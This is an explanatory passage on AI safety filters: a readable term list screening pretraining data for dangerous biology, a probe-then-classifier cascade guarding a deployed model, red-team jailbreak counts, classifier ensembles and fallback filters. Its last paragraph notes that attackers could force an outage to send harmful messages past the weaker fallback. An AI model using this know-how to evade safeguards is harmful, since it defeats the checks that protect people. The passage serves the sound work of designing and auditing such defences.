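O'Brien and colleagues used a readable list of terms as the first stage of their training-data filter. The list works like a naive Bayes model that gives every term the same weight and flags documents containing at least two of them. It cleared 91.58% of the pretraining documents, or about 375 million, on ordinary processors. When a neural network reviewed all the rest, building and running the whole filter took 0.83% as much compute as training the language model.

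They also trained a model without any document that the list had flagged, which made the neural network unnecessary:

| Filter | Average on general tests | Average on questions about dangerous biology |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.05% | 39.66% |
| List alone | 55.53% | 29.90% |
| List, then neural network | 57.37% | 30.50% |

Discarding everything the list flagged lowered scores on the general tests by about half a percentage point. The largest drop was 1.7 points on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Differences this small may be due to chance, since the model with the two-stage filter did better than the one with no filter. A model meant for biologists would presumably lose more than these tests show.

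Low precision is acceptable for the list because wrongly removing a document does little harm. The model can usually learn the same facts from other documents. A request filter that wrongly blocked 8% of messages, however, would be unusable.

In the two-stage version, the list controls the misses, and an auditor can read it. The neural network only receives documents that the list has flagged, and it can return them to the training data. It therefore controls most of the wrong removals, and nobody can read it. If the list is used alone, it controls both kinds of error, and an auditor can still read it.

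Neither reading the list nor the published tests can show how many dangerous documents it misses. The 98% recall was measured largely on scientific papers and rewritten versions of them. The list had already flagged every web document in the second test set, so those documents couldn't reveal a miss. To estimate the misses, someone would have to label a random sample of the 375 million cleared documents. If all 3,000 documents in a sample proved harmless, we could be about 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of the cleared documents are dangerous, which could still mean 375,000 dangerous documents.

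### An activation probe before a neural classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a cascade that Anthropic tested on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The first stage is a probe, which adds up the model's own activations with fitted weights. It scores every exchange while the model is writing its answer and sends about 5.5% of exchanges to a classifier fine-tuned from a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score for these is

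0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The system ultimately flagged 0.05% of traffic, so more than 99 of every 100 exchanges that the probe flagged were allowed through. Cunningham and colleagues explain that a first stage can produce many false positives if its flags only lead to closer examination.

The probe also adds very little compute, because the protected model computes the activations anyway. In an earlier version, a small language model screened exchanges first, using about a third as much compute per exchange as the second classifier. Only about 10% of exchanges went on to the second classifier, but the first stage used 77% of the total compute because it had to read everything. With the probe, the cascade needs about a fortieth of the compute of a single large classifier that reads every exchange.

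Naive Bayes would use about as little compute as the probe, so the reason to replace the probe with it would be readability. Both scores are sums, but the probe's terms are activations without names, so an auditor of the present system can read little beyond the thresholds and the two multipliers. The probe alone decides which exchanges pass without a second look, so many of the misses depend on it, while the wrong flags depend on both the probe and the Haiku classifier. A readable replacement would probably catch fewer attacks. In a test on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to break the safeguards, the probe did almost as well as the Haiku classifier, which is a high standard for a model that counts words.

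Nobody can read the system, so the evidence on misses comes from attacks. Testers made about 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness, an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. Testers of the earlier cascade found five serious weaknesses in 569,000 attempts. The rate fell from 0.009 to 0.005 per thousand attempts, but the difference could easily be chance. At the old rate, testers making 198,000 attempts would find one weakness or none about half the time.

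### Second opinions and fallbacks

Blocking every message that either classifier flags gives high recall but far too many wrong flags. It is more practical to block only what the neural classifier flags and use the count-based model to pick out other messages for human review. In the example with 100 harmful messages, the neural classifier misses five, and the count-based model flags four or five of these. Reviewers would read about 49,500 harmless messages to find them. With a stricter threshold, at which the count-based model has 40% recall and a 0.05% false positive rate, reviewers would read about 500 harmless messages to find two of the five.

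Combining two classifiers only works if they make different mistakes. On prompts from familiar sources, Majhi and colleagues found that only 23% of the errors made by a support vector machine and Mamba overlapped. Cunningham and colleagues found that combining their probe with a language-model classifier worked better than combining two language-model classifiers, whose scores were more alike. A word-based classifier is likely to be least useful as a second opinion on attacks from new sources, because it misses most of them.

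An auditor can see why the count-based model flagged a message for review, but not why the neural classifier passed or blocked it. The count-based model therefore determines only which of the neural classifier's misses reviewers have a chance to find. An outside auditor with the labeled examples and a sample of the neural classifier's decisions could set up the same comparison without the developer's help.

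The count-based model serves as a fallback when the neural classifier is overloaded or broken. Without it, the system would have to pass everything, which leaves it unprotected, or block everything, which makes it useless until someone fixes the fault. During the outage, the fallback limits both missed harm and wrongly blocked harmless content, and an auditor can read the whole filter. It needs its own threshold because a score of 2 doesn't mean the same thing in both classifiers.

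If the neural classifier is down 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year, relying on the fallback lowers average recall only from 95% to 94.995% at the rates in the example. But this average is misleading if attackers can cause the outage, for instance by flooding the service with requests. They would then send their harmful messages while the weaker filter was running, and recall on those messages would be 90%.
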